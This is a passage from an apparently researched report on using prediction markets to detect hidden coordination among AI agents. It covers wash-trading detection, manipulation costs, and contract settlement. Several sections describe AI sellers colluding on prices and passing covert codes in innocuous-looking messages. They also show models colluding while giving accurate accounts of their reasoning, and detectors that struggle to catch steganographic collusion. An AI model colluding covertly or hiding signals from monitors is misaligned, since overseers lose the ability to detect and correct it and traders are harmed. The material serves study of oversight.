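If two wallets always close their positions and trade only with each other, their scores start at 1 and stay there. If a market maker always closes its positions, but its customers trade only with it and hold their shares until settlement, the market maker's score starts at 1 and settles at 0.67, while the customers' scores start at 0 and settle at 0.33. The method flags a trade only if both wallets score above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold separately for each contract, between 0.8 and 0.99, at the level that best separated the suspected wallets from everyone else.

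The method flagged about a quarter of all shares ever traded on Polymarket. The flagged portion of weekly volume peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. The method flagged 45% of volume in sports contracts and 3% in cryptocurrency contracts.

Nobody has a list of the true wash traders, so Sirolly and colleagues checked their results against evidence that their method had not used. They found 1,028 wallets connected by direct transfers of money, most of which they could trace back to a single wallet. These wallets had traded $407 million and lost only $511 between them. The method had flagged 99.9% of the trading within this group. But it flagged only 8.7% of the trading within another group of 890 wallets, and none within a group of 1,816, although almost all of those 1,816 had been created within 18 minutes of one another.

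*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used a simpler test, which looked for trades with the same wallet on both sides and for immediate round trips. It found a far smaller share of suspect trading, with a median of 0.97% in a sample of 600 Polymarket contracts. The two studies used different samples, but much of the gap probably comes from schemes that involve several accounts, which the simpler test can't detect.

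The network method handles traders that think alike well. Copies of one model that react to the same news mostly want the same side of the contract, so they buy from other people and not from each other. But the ring in the earlier examples, which bought "no" shares to keep a price low, would also buy from outsiders. Its members would hold their shares until settlement, so their starting scores would be zero. The method detects inflated volume, and an investigator looking for a ring that holds down a price would need a different starting score. She could still use the records of transfers and of when accounts opened.

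### Comparing a partner with an outsider

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, October 2026) comes closer to telling coordinated traders from traders that think alike. The experiment used the simulated metal market of Agrawal and colleagues, with three AI sellers and three AI buyers. In some sessions, two of the sellers shared a code. The second seller was to hold its price if the first seller's message began with S, and lower it if the message began with L. To anyone else, the messages looked like ordinary remarks about the market.

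The test replaces the message in the second seller's prompt with a paraphrase. It then reruns the model several times on each version and compares how often the model lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price. The difference is half the sum of the absolute changes in these four shares. If the seller holds its price 90% of the time with the original message and 30% with the paraphrase, and lowers it the rest of the time, the difference is 0.6. An honest seller should hardly react, since the meaning hasn't changed.

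An outsider then goes through the same procedure. It is a fresh copy of the same model that gets the same public information but not the private instruction or the partner's notes. Subtracting the outsider's reaction from the partner's removes the effect of any habit that all copies of the model share. Correlations between trades can't remove that effect.

With the code, the gap between partner and outsider was 0.59 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75). It was about as large when the first seller also announced a plan in plain words, whether or not the plan matched the code. In the three kinds of market without a code, the average gap ranged from −0.10 to −0.01. Each result is based on 40 turns from ten markets.

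For comparison, Denamganaï had Claude Haiku 5.5 read the messages and judge whether anyone was colluding. When it saw only the first seller's messages, it answered no for all 50 markets. When it saw every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten honest markets, because honest sellers also talked openly about minimum prices, but only six of the ten markets with the code alone.

These results come from one model and a code that the experimenter supplied. A script wrote the first seller's messages, so the experiment doesn't show that AI agents would invent such a code themselves. The test also found nothing when two sellers shared a bonus and sent only neutral messages, because their messages contained no code.

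Copies of one model pose a further problem because they may coordinate without a private signal. Each can pick the option that stands out, which economists call a focal point, and expect the others to do the same. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to study how more than 20 models coordinate without communicating. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites a finding by Hayler and colleagues that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. If the copies' shared understanding comes from the model itself, the outsider has it too, and the gap shrinks towards zero.

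### Reading what the agents write

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer could search it for signs of collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether this reasoning reliably indicates collusion. They had nine models play a 300-round pricing game, in which two or three copies of the same model competed as sellers. They measured collusion by profit, with 0 for the competitive level and 1 for a perfect cartel.

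Another model read each seller's reasoning and listed what the seller said it was responding to, such as its rival's last price. Lee and Park then used statistical tests to find what had actually predicted the seller's behaviour, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the two matched. The table shows the four models that earned more than they could have under competition. The other five earned less.

| Model | Collusion, two sellers | Collusion, three sellers | Match between reasoning and behaviour, two sellers |
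|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

GPT-5 described its own behaviour most accurately and still kept prices above the competitive level. Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and described the influences on its prices poorly, but it openly stated its intention to cooperate. Collusion and accurate reasoning were not significantly related across the nine models. An overseer therefore can't clear an agent of collusion just because its account of itself is accurate.

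In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues cite this study for the conclusion that reading the reasoning alone cannot detect collusion. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because Lee and Park didn't measure how many colluding sellers a reader of the reasoning would catch or how many honest ones the reader would accuse. They acknowledge that someone could have recognised the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning. GPT-5.2's talk of price wars in Tran and Yu's experiments suggests that false alarms are also a risk. To tell a ring from traders that think alike, an overseer would need to find passages in which an agent relies on what particular other agents will do.

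### When the agents have different owners

Often no single overseer can read the agents' reasoning, because the agents belong to several companies. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that uses only messages, actions and their timing. One part shuffles the agents' identities in the records. If nobody is colluding, it shouldn't matter which agent is which, so a pattern that disappears after shuffling suggests that particular agents are favouring one another. The detector combines several such measures and sets its alarm threshold so that only 1% of sessions known to be honest would trigger it, or 0.1% in a stricter version.

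The paper contains no measurements of how well this works. Its tables of results hold placeholder numbers, labelled as such, for experiments that Ghanem had yet to run. It does prove a limit that applies to every detector of this kind. Let α be the rate of false alarms and ε the relative entropy between honest and colluding behaviour, which measures how different the two look from outside. The share of colluders that any test can catch is then at most

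α + √(ε/2).

If ε is 0.005 for a single decision, a test that allows 1% false alarms can catch at most 6% of colluders from that decision. More independent decisions provide more evidence, but by the same formula, catching 90% would take at least 317 of them. Few accounts would trade that often in a contract on hidden coordination. Honest copies of one model are even harder to tell from colluders, because they already act alike.

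Ghanem contrasts this approach with Colosseum, a test that measures regret, meaning how much more an agent could have earned by acting differently. The test suits the kind of joint restraint described earlier, and it works best when coordination visibly distorts the outcome.

### Most flagged accounts would be innocent

Even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent accounts if rings are rare. Suppose 10,000 accounts trade on an exchange and 10 of them belong to a ring. A test that catches 90% of ring members and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts will flag 9 ring members and about 100 innocent accounts. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged accounts, or about 8%, belong to the ring.

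With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test would flag 19 accounts, about half of them guilty. That might justify a closer look at each account, but hardly freezing its money. Adding a second test as accurate as the original test would narrow the original 109 accounts to about nine, only one of them innocent, if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. A check for shared funding might do so, but a second measure of how closely the accounts' trades match would probably flag the same innocent accounts again.

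Searching for pairs of accounts is harder still. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs, and the ring's ten accounts form only 45 of those. At the same accuracy, the test would flag about 40 pairs from the ring and 500,000 innocent pairs. If the false alarms were scattered at random, ten accounts that were nearly all linked to one another would still stand out, but copies of one model would be linked in clusters too.

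For the same reason, an average false-alarm rate can mislead. If 500 of the accounts run on one model, the test may flag none of them in a quiet week and all 500 after a big news story. An investigator should therefore measure false alarms on groups of accounts known to share a model without coordinating.

### Who could run these tests

Anyone can search a public blockchain for shared funding or for accounts that trade mainly with each other, as Sirolly and colleagues did. But the wallets are pseudonymous, so an outsider who finds a suspicious group usually can't tell who owns the wallets or which model controls them. The blockchain also leaves out offers that nobody accepted, which makes wide spreads and joint restraint harder to study.

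An exchange has records of offers as well as trades. If it verifies its customers' identities, as Kalshi does, it can also check whether a group of accounts has one owner. But it wouldn't necessarily know whether an owner trades by hand or through an AI agent, or what the agent's instructions were.

The AI developer can read its agents' instructions and what they wrote, at least when they run on its own servers. It can rerun a prompt and replace the agent's partner with an outsider. Some agents also keep notes that would help, such as those that traded on Polymarket in *Prediction Arena*, which could store their beliefs about the market and their plans for later trades. But the developer doesn't see competitors' agents or models that customers download and run themselves, and it may not know which wallet an agent trades through.

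An exchange could give a developer the times of suspicious orders, and the developer could look for and test the prompts behind them. If the agents came from several developers, each developer would have to do the same. Ren and colleagues found no study that had recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

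## What it costs to hold a thin market at a false price

A ring has to pay to hold a false price even if nobody can identify it from the trading records. Suppose the evidence justifies 40 cents for a contract that pays if somebody exposes the ring, and the ring holds the price at 10. Anyone who knows the evidence can buy a share worth 40 cents for 10, and the ring has to keep selling to these buyers or let the price rise. How long it can keep selling depends on how many informed buyers there are and how much money each side has.

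### Why a false price should correct itself

Robin Hanson argues that people who try to distort a prediction market make it more accurate on average. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls them "in essence noise traders" and argues that the chance to win their money attracts informed traders. He accepts that a manipulator's order moves the price if everyone else trades as before, but says that traders who expect manipulators bet more and do more research.

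The Hanson and Oprea model described earlier supports this argument when the other traders don't know which price the manipulator wants. The manipulator's average target then has no effect on prices, presumably because the other traders expect a push in that direction and allow for it.

Kyle's formulas suggest that the gain in accuracy comes from attracting more informed traders. In the earlier example, an insider in a 5-cent contract could expect to make about $109 when noise traders' purchases typically varied by 1,000 shares. If a manipulator adds unpredictable orders that vary by 2,000 shares, the total noise rises to about 2,236 shares and the insider's expected profit to $244. The price is no more accurate, because her larger orders only make up for the extra noise. It becomes more accurate if the higher profit leads somebody else to find out what she knows. With two informed traders,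 the earlier formula for competing traders implies that a single round of trading closes two-thirds of the gap to the true value instead of half.

So the argument holds only if outsiders can spend less on finding out what the ring has done than they stand to win, which may be impossible if only the ring's members know. The outsiders also need enough money to move the price back and some reason to suspect manipulation. Without that suspicion, they may take a low price as evidence that nothing is wrong.

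A reader of Hanson's post argued that other traders can't tell an insider with private evidence from a manipulator pretending to be one, so if they trade against the manipulator, they should trade against the insider too. If an employee raises the price to 40 cents because of what she read in the logs, other traders might push it back down even if the ring does nothing.

Hanson also assumes that manipulators' trades are unrelated to the truth. A coal company might want a climate forecast lowered whether or not the forecast is right. A ring has coordination to hide only if it is really coordinating, so its "no" purchases are evidence for "yes". Alert traders could in principle use that evidence, but honest sceptics also buy "no" shares, so the ring's purchases may be hard to identify.

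### Laboratory markets and old elections

Most of the early experiments favoured Hanson's side. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 study in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders extra when the median price was high. The other traders knew which way the paid traders would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. A follow-up by Oprea and colleagues added observers who watched the market and guessed the outcome. Manipulators earned a bonus for steering those guesses towards a target chosen without regard to the truth. The manipulators tried, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

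Rhode and Strumpf reached a similar conclusion outside the laboratory. They studied attempts to manipulate American political betting markets. They also made 15 bets of their own on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, in two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election. Almost every attempt they examined moved prices at first, but other traders soon pushed them back near their earlier levels.

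*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) sets out the limits of this evidence. Nobody knows what a historical price would have been without the attack, so it is hard to say how much of the attack's effect lasted. The Iowa experiment was too small to detect weak but lasting effects. Prices in presidential election markets are also easy to correct, because thousands of people follow the same polls and have a view about the right price.

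Deck and colleagues ran an experiment that strongly favored the manipulator. Eight traders each received a clue, right two-thirds of the time, about whether a share would pay 100 units or nothing. In 16 of the 20 rounds, they traded alongside a manipulator who knew the answer and held a third of all the money. Trading profits and losses did not affect the manipulator's pay, which depended only on how badly 30 forecasters watching the market invested their own budgets.

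The correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all eight clues was 0.69 in one session without manipulators and 0.59 in another, where the traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. The average price in that session stayed between 46 and 72 whatever the clues implied, so it gave the forecasters almost no information. Each figure comes from a single group of eight traders, and another group might have resisted the manipulation better.

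This manipulator resembles a ring much more than the manipulators in the earlier experiments did. Deck and colleagues compare it to a terrorist who has chosen a target and wants the security services to guard another. Like this manipulator, a ring knows the truth, wants to hide it, and may care little about its losses. The earlier manipulators pushed prices in a direction that everyone knew or that was unrelated to the truth, and they bore their own losses.

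Deck and colleagues found that the manipulators mainly distorted the prices of completed trades, while the offers still waiting in the order book remained informative. Those offers could help an overseer, but a manipulator with enough money can distort them too, as one trader apparently did in 2012.

### The trader who bet on Romney

*Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every trade in Intrade's market on the winner of the 2012 presidential election. One account placed more than a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney to win and about a fifth of the money bet on Barack Obama to lose. The account lost almost $6.9 million.

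The account kept very large standing offers to buy Romney contracts and sell Obama contracts. Anyone who wanted to push Romney's price down first had to sell to this trader until the offers ran out. Rothschild and Sethi call the offers a "firewall". For several hours on election day, and at other critical moments in the campaign, Intrade's prices hardly moved while those on Betfair, a larger exchange, moved sharply. The trader withdrew the offers just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, and Intrade's prices immediately jumped to match Betfair's.

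Rothschild and Sethi call this evidence suggestive. They think the trader may have wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout among Romney's supporters. A trader who stubbornly believed Romney would win might have left a similar record and given up when the polls closed. Either way, one person with enough money held back a price that many informed people wanted to move, though the clearest episodes lasted only hours.

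A ring could use the same method to keep a price low without making a sudden trade that attracts attention. It could leave a large offer to sell "yes" shares at 10 cents, and the price would stay flat as informed traders bought from it. In 2012 an observer could at least compare Intrade with Betfair, but a contract on the conduct of one company's AI agents might trade on only one exchange.

### Random bets on Manifold

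The best evidence on how long a false price lasts comes from Rasooly and Rozzi, who manipulated hundreds of markets on Manifold, a site where users create their own questions and bet in a currency called mana. During the experiment, 100 mana cost a dollar. Users couldn't turn mana back into cash, but they could donate it to charity at the same rate.

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "no" shares in another until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. Because the assignment was random and the sample was large, any later difference between the groups probably came from the bets.

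| Time after the bets | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups, in points | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Other traders corrected the prices, as Hanson would expect, but slowly, and more than half of the original push remained after two months. By comparison, when the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them minutes later, their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Races are frequent, and regular bettors may broadly agree on what a horse's odds should be, but nobody has that kind of experience with one-off questions.

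Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders learn from the price itself. A trader who sees 55% where she would have seen 50% may conclude that someone has information she lacks and raise her own estimate. In a simulation with 11 traders who ignored the price when forming beliefs, trading eventually undid 40% of a 5-point push. With 61 such traders, it undid 82%. When traders took the market price as their own belief, trading undid none of the push.

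The model also predicts which markets recover faster, and the experimental results broadly match. The table shows the share of the push that traders had reversed after a week.

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
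| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and markets with these features may differ in other ways too. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, traders had undone only 37% of the push after a week. A contract on hidden coordination would probably lack the most helpful features. No outside source would publish odds on it, and weeks might pass without a trade because there would be no news.

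Manifold later introduced a currency that users could redeem for dollars at close to one for one, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used it. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6 after six days, so traders had undone about 42% of the push by then. These markets were busier than the average market in the main experiment. When Rasooly and Rozzi compared only markets with recent trading, prices corrected about as fast with either currency, so real money doesn't seem to make much difference by itself.

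The researchers think their results understate the danger, since they made only one bet in each market and a determined manipulator would bet again. On the other hand, a 5-point move looks plausible, and they suspect traders would find a very large one less convincing. If a ring suddenly pushed a price from 40 cents to 10, traders might reverse more of the change.

### The price of a push under the constant-product rule

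Manifold's markets were cheap to move because their pools were small. Manifold uses an automated market maker that holds a pool of y yes shares and n no shares and quotes a yes price of

p = n / (n + y).

When a trader spends x, the program creates x new shares of each kind and adds them to the pool. It then gives her as many yes shares as it takes to bring the product of the two holdings back to its old value. If she receives q shares,

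(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn.

This is the constant-product rule. (Manifold uses a slightly more general version for markets that don't open at 50%.)

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, so that the price is 50%. At a price of 55%, the ratio of no shares to yes shares must be 55 to 45, and the two numbers must still multiply to a million, so the pool holds 1,105.5 no shares and 904.5 yes shares. To move the price there, a trader spends 105.5 units and receives 201 yes shares. If the units are mana, that was about $1.06. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by 5 points.

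In general, a trader who raises the price from p0 to p1 pays

√(yn) × [√(p1/(1 − p1)) − √(p0/(1 − p0))].

The cost is proportional to the size of the pool, so with 10,000 shares of each kind the same push costs 1,055 units. Lowering the "yes" price costs the same as raising the "no" price by the same amount.

After pushing the price, the ring has to keep spending to hold it there if other traders disagree with it. Suppose √(yn) is $1,000 in a pool where the ring has the price at 10 cents. An employee who has read the logs spends $483 on 2,258 yes shares, which raises the price to 40 cents. To bring it back to 10, the ring has to buy 2,258 no shares for $1,775. The pool is then as it was before her trade, so the ring has in effect taken the other side of her bet, tying up $3.67 for every dollar she spent.

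If the chance of exposure really is 40%, she expects to make $420 and the ring expects to lose that much. If five employees did this in turn, the ring would lose $2,100 on average and have almost $8,900 tied up until settlement. A ring that correctly expects to stay hidden would profit from its "no" shares, as in the earlier example, but it still needs the $8,900 up front.

A larger pool makes a false price more expensive to create, and also more expensive to correct. With a pool ten times as large, the employee's $483 would raise the price only from 10 cents to 12.7. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of a given size to last longer in very large markets, because traders who have limited money or are averse to risk would find it harder to undo. They also think a costly trade may look more like it came from someone who knows something. Nobody has tested either prediction. A sponsor who enlarges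 the pool therefore needs to be fairly sure that the people who know the secret can afford to correct a false price.

### How much of the money a ring would need

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader who always values the contract 10 points too high. The rich trader needed about 40% of all the money to distort the price meaningfully. The informed traders made larger profits when the rich trader was present, as Hanson's argument requires.

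Smart and colleagues also derived a simple formula for the error once the price stops moving:

error in the price = rich trader's share of the money × error in the rich trader's valuation.

If traders with 40% of the money value a contract 10 points too high, its price will be 4 points too high. If the evidence justifies a price of 40 cents and a ring trades as though the contract were worthless, the ring's valuation is 40 points too low. To hold the price at 10 cents, which is 30 points too low, the ring would need three-quarters of the money, or $3 for every dollar that other traders have.

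That result depends on all the other traders continuing to receive good evidence about the truth, as they do in the simulation. In the version of the model behind the formula, a trader who accepts the current price has no reason to place an order, so her money does nothing to correct it. If outsiders bring $10,000 to a contract and all of them know the evidence, the ring needs $30,000 to hold the false price. It needs only $3,000 if just $1,000 of the outsiders' money belongs to people who know the evidence and the others accept the price.

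Smart and colleagues simulated markets in which a trader with 30% of the money had distorted the price and the other traders copied that price to different degrees. Slight or moderate copying had little effect on how fast the price recovered. When every other trader copied the price completely, the error shrank more slowly and the price swung back and forth. Traders who were slow to change their minds also delayed the recovery.

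The laboratory manipulators held a third of the money, and the Romney trader placed more than a third of the bets on his candidate. These shares are close to the 40% in the simulation, but they measure different things, and the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, they suggest that a ring would have to be a very large trader in its market, which would be harder in some markets than in others.

CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that contracts on the winner of the football World Cup had drawn more than $5.4 billion on Polymarket and Kalshi by late July. A ring of AI agents would have little chance of dominating trading on that scale. The 24 contracts on House districts described earlier, however, drew less than $250,000 in total, about $10,000 each. The average market in the main Manifold experiment was smaller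 still, with 27 traders and a total volume of 1,879 mana, worth about $19. Artificial intelligence was the most common subject in that sample, with 103 markets.

A contract on whether one developer's agents had secretly coordinated would probably fall between the Manifold markets and the House districts in trading volume, unless a scandal made it famous. Volume counts every trade, so it isn't the same as the money traders have available, but a ring with a few thousand dollars might well be the largest trader in such a contract. A company could easily find that much, but agents acting without their owners' knowledge might not, because they have only the money they have been given or have earned.

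### Distant deadlines

A contract on hidden coordination needs a long deadline, which would discourage some of the traders who could correct a false price. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains why. A trader who pays 45 cents for a contract share worth 50 expects to gain 11%. That is an excellent return over a week, but over two years she could earn 8% without risk from government bonds at 4% a year, or perhaps 20% from stocks, so she may leave the false price uncorrected.

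Long deadlines protect a false alarm better than a false reassurance, at least when the true chance is low. Suppose a contract is worth 10 cents and a ring has pushed it down to 5 to give false reassurance. Someone who buys at 5 cents expects to double her money, which is attractive even over two years. If the ring instead pushes the price up to 15 cents to cause a false alarm, correcting it means buying "no" shares at 85 cents that are worth 90, for an expected gain of about 6%, which is less than the bonds pay.

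Maresca cites a model by Antweiler in which this imbalance pulls prices towards 50 cents. He also cites Page and Clemen, who studied 1,787 markets on Intrade and found that prices were fairly accurate close to settlement but biased towards 50 cents for distant events. In markets with more than 100 days to run, they estimated the bias at 4.7 to 10.9 points.

Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, at 3.25% and 4% a year respectively when Maresca wrote. To test whether this helps, he ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders built on GPT-5.2. Every trader started with $10,000 and private evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. The event was four days away in half of the markets and two years away in the other half, and half of each group paid interest. The traders could put any remaining cash into a safe investment or a risky one.

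| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price, in points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in the contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between best offers to buy and sell, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The longer deadline added only 0.72 points of error, about a tenth of what Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicts, and interest removed about 83% of that added error. The deadline affected participation much more. Without interest, traders committed less than a quarter as much of their wealth to the two-year contract as to the four-day one. Interest brought most of that money back but did not clearly narrow the final gap between offers.

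Maresca suggests that the returning money could make long contracts harder to manipulate, since Rasooly and Rozzi found thin markets easier to move. His experiment had no manipulator, so it didn't test this. All of his traders also had good evidence about the event, whereas much of the money that interest attracts to a contract on a secret might come from people who know nothing about the secret and accept the market price.

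Interest also lowers the ring's costs. The platforms pay it on the current value of a position, so at 4% a year a no share worth 95 cents earns 3.8 cents and a yes share worth 5 cents earns 0.2 cents. A ring that had spent $1,792 on 2,097 no shares to push the price from 30 cents to 5, as in the earlier example, would receive about $80 a year while the price stayed there. That is slightly more than the $72 the same money would have earned in government bonds at 4%.

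## Who decides that hidden coordination took place, and whether the decision can be rigged

A ring that holds down a contract's price loses money only if the contract settles correctly. If the ring can get a "no" decision, its "no" shares pay in full however strong the evidence of coordination, and the informed traders who bet against it lose. Influencing the settlement may therefore cost the ring less than holding down the price for months.

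### Drafting the contract

Suppose a sponsor lists this question: "By 31 December 2027, will a named evaluator report that AI agents of two companies coordinated without authorisation?" Traders could argue about almost every part of it.

"Coordinated" is the hardest word in this contract to define. Agents that leave each other messages and then act on them would count under almost any definition. Two market-making programs that keep their spreads wide without exchanging messages might or might not count, and copies of one model that buy the same shares for the same reason shouldn't. The Hugging Face attack would not have settled the contract as "yes", because all the agents belonged to OpenAI.

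A contract on the forecasting site Manifold, *AI honesty #3*, shows how a vague central term can leave traders unsure what they are betting on. The bet is on whether, by 2027, there will be interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, that can detect when an AI is being deceptive. The contract's creator admitted to having no clear definition of "deceptive" and made the publication of a clear definition part of the question. One trader declined to trade until the terms were clearer. Another asked whether the detection had to be reliable. The creator replied that a tool with almost no false alarms would count if it caught 30% of deceptions but not if it caught 1%. That reply doesn't cover a tool that catches 10%, so a trader who expects one still can't tell which side to buy.

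"Without authorisation" is hard to judge when a company tolerates something it never approved. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, knew about the message board in June 2026 and let the evaluation continue. Such a company could later say it had or hadn't permitted the messages, whichever suited it.

"Report" might mean a published finding, a confidential letter to a regulator or a blog post that calls the evidence "consistent with" coordination. Traders have disagreed over a simpler word, "live", in a contract on whether Polymarket's US platform would go live before the end of 2025. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers that November, and the question of whether this counted went to a vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

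The choice of judge matters too, because an outside evaluator can usually read a company's logs only if the company agrees. If either company refuses, the evaluator may have nothing to report and the contract settles "no", so the accused could partly decide the result.

The last problem is coordination that takes place before the deadline but comes to light afterwards. This happened in 2026 with a Polymarket contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. The contract settled "no". Two traders sued in July, alleging that Polymarket had added wording that in effect required public confirmation by the deadline, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of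 Strategy bitcoin sale market*. They also say that the filing in which Strategy disclosed the sale was the contract's designated source, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026). Disclosure was delayed by a day or so in this case, and by almost three months in the case of OpenAI's message board.

A tighter contract could pay if METR publishes a report by 30 June 2028 finding that, before 31 December 2027, agents run by two different companies exchanged messages and acted on them, and that neither company had approved the exchange in writing beforehand. A judge could apply this wording with fewer arguments, but it leaves out tacit collusion entirely. Agents that had read the contract could also coordinate in some way it doesn't cover.

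### The minerals contract

Kalshi settles its own contracts. Polymarket leaves most of the work of settling contracts to outsiders, who use a blockchain system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, which ranges from two hours to two days. Only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Holders of the UMA token vote on disputed answers, and those who have committed more tokens get more votes.

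In March 2025 this process paid out on an event that hadn't happened. Traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that somebody proposed "yes" although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement. Another user challenged the answer, but the settlement process accepted it. A CoinDesk story, *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack*, blamed a voter called BornTooLate.eth, who held about 1.3 million tokens and was among the five largest voters. The story also found that nobody seemed to have made a large profit, so the motive is unclear. According to cryptonewz (2025), Polymarket conceded that the contract had settled too soon but denied that this was a "market failure" deserving refunds.

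The votes were still concentrated months later. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA votes and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any dispute. It also notes that voters do best by agreeing with the majority. The truth is usually the obvious answer to pick, but a voter who expects the largest holders to back a false answer has reason to join them.

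UMA's designers intended that buying control of the vote would cost more than anyone could gain by it. Liu and colleagues tested this on 3,029 challenged markets, using the money at stake in each as an estimate of the possible gain. In 24 of them, that estimate exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. A thinly traded contract on AI coordination would probably have too little money at stake to be among them. But a group trying to hide its coordination might pay more for a false decision than it could win on the contract.

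*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes that language models settle the clearer cases and leave ambiguous ones to people. That may work well for football results, but in a dispute about the conduct of AI agents, the model judging the case could be a copy of the one that ran the agents.

### The last ten seconds of a bitcoin contract

Traders can rig a market's outcome without influencing a judge if they can change the event being bet on. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract pays $1 if the price of bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute interval as at the start. Until August 2026, it settled on single readings of a price compiled from many exchanges, so a trader could buy "up" shares cheaply and then buy enough bitcoin in the last few seconds to lift the final reading above the first.

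*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a study from Stanford and Singapore Management University, found signs of this as soon as the contract launched in February. On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds jumped by about 50%. Prices partly reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the orders were not based on real news.

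The researchers labeled an interval manipulated if its final trading was among the most unusually lopsided 10%, which gave about 1,600 intervals. When that trading went against a side priced at 90 cents or more, the side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal intervals. A group of 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, made $8.2 million in the manipulated intervals and roughly broke even in the rest. Both results depend partly on how the researchers selected their cases. A large order moves the price whatever its motive, and they picked the 821 wallets because they had made money in these intervals.

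Better evidence came from a rule change in August, when Polymarket began to settle the contract on average prices, soon taken over 60 seconds, so that a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as far. After the change, the imbalance in those seconds fell from 30% above its level before the contract existed to 13% above it. Dai and colleagues also followed 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated intervals during the 79 days before the change. Over 79 days afterwards, those wallets made $8,000 in such intervals, though about two-thirds of them had stopped trading the contract.

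A contract that pays as soon as an evaluator finds one suspicious message is as vulnerable to manipulation as one that settles on a single price reading, because agents could stage one message with almost no effort. A sponsor could instead require a pattern that lasted for weeks and appeared in both companies' records, which would be much harder to stage.

### Pressure on the people who report

In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground outside Jerusalem. Traders had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket contract about Iranian strikes on Israel. Intercepted missiles didn't count, so some traders would lose their bets if his report stood. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) reports that strangers asked him to correct the story and that someone circulated a forged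 screenshot in which he appeared to agree. A man with a bet on the contract offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. One person threatened Fabian's life, complaining that the report would cost him and others $900,000.

People close to a source can also profit without threatening anyone. The White House disclosed that a teleprompter operator had lost his job after allegedly betting on President Trump's speeches (Sen, 2026, *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny*). Someone in that position may know the words in advance and might be able to change them.

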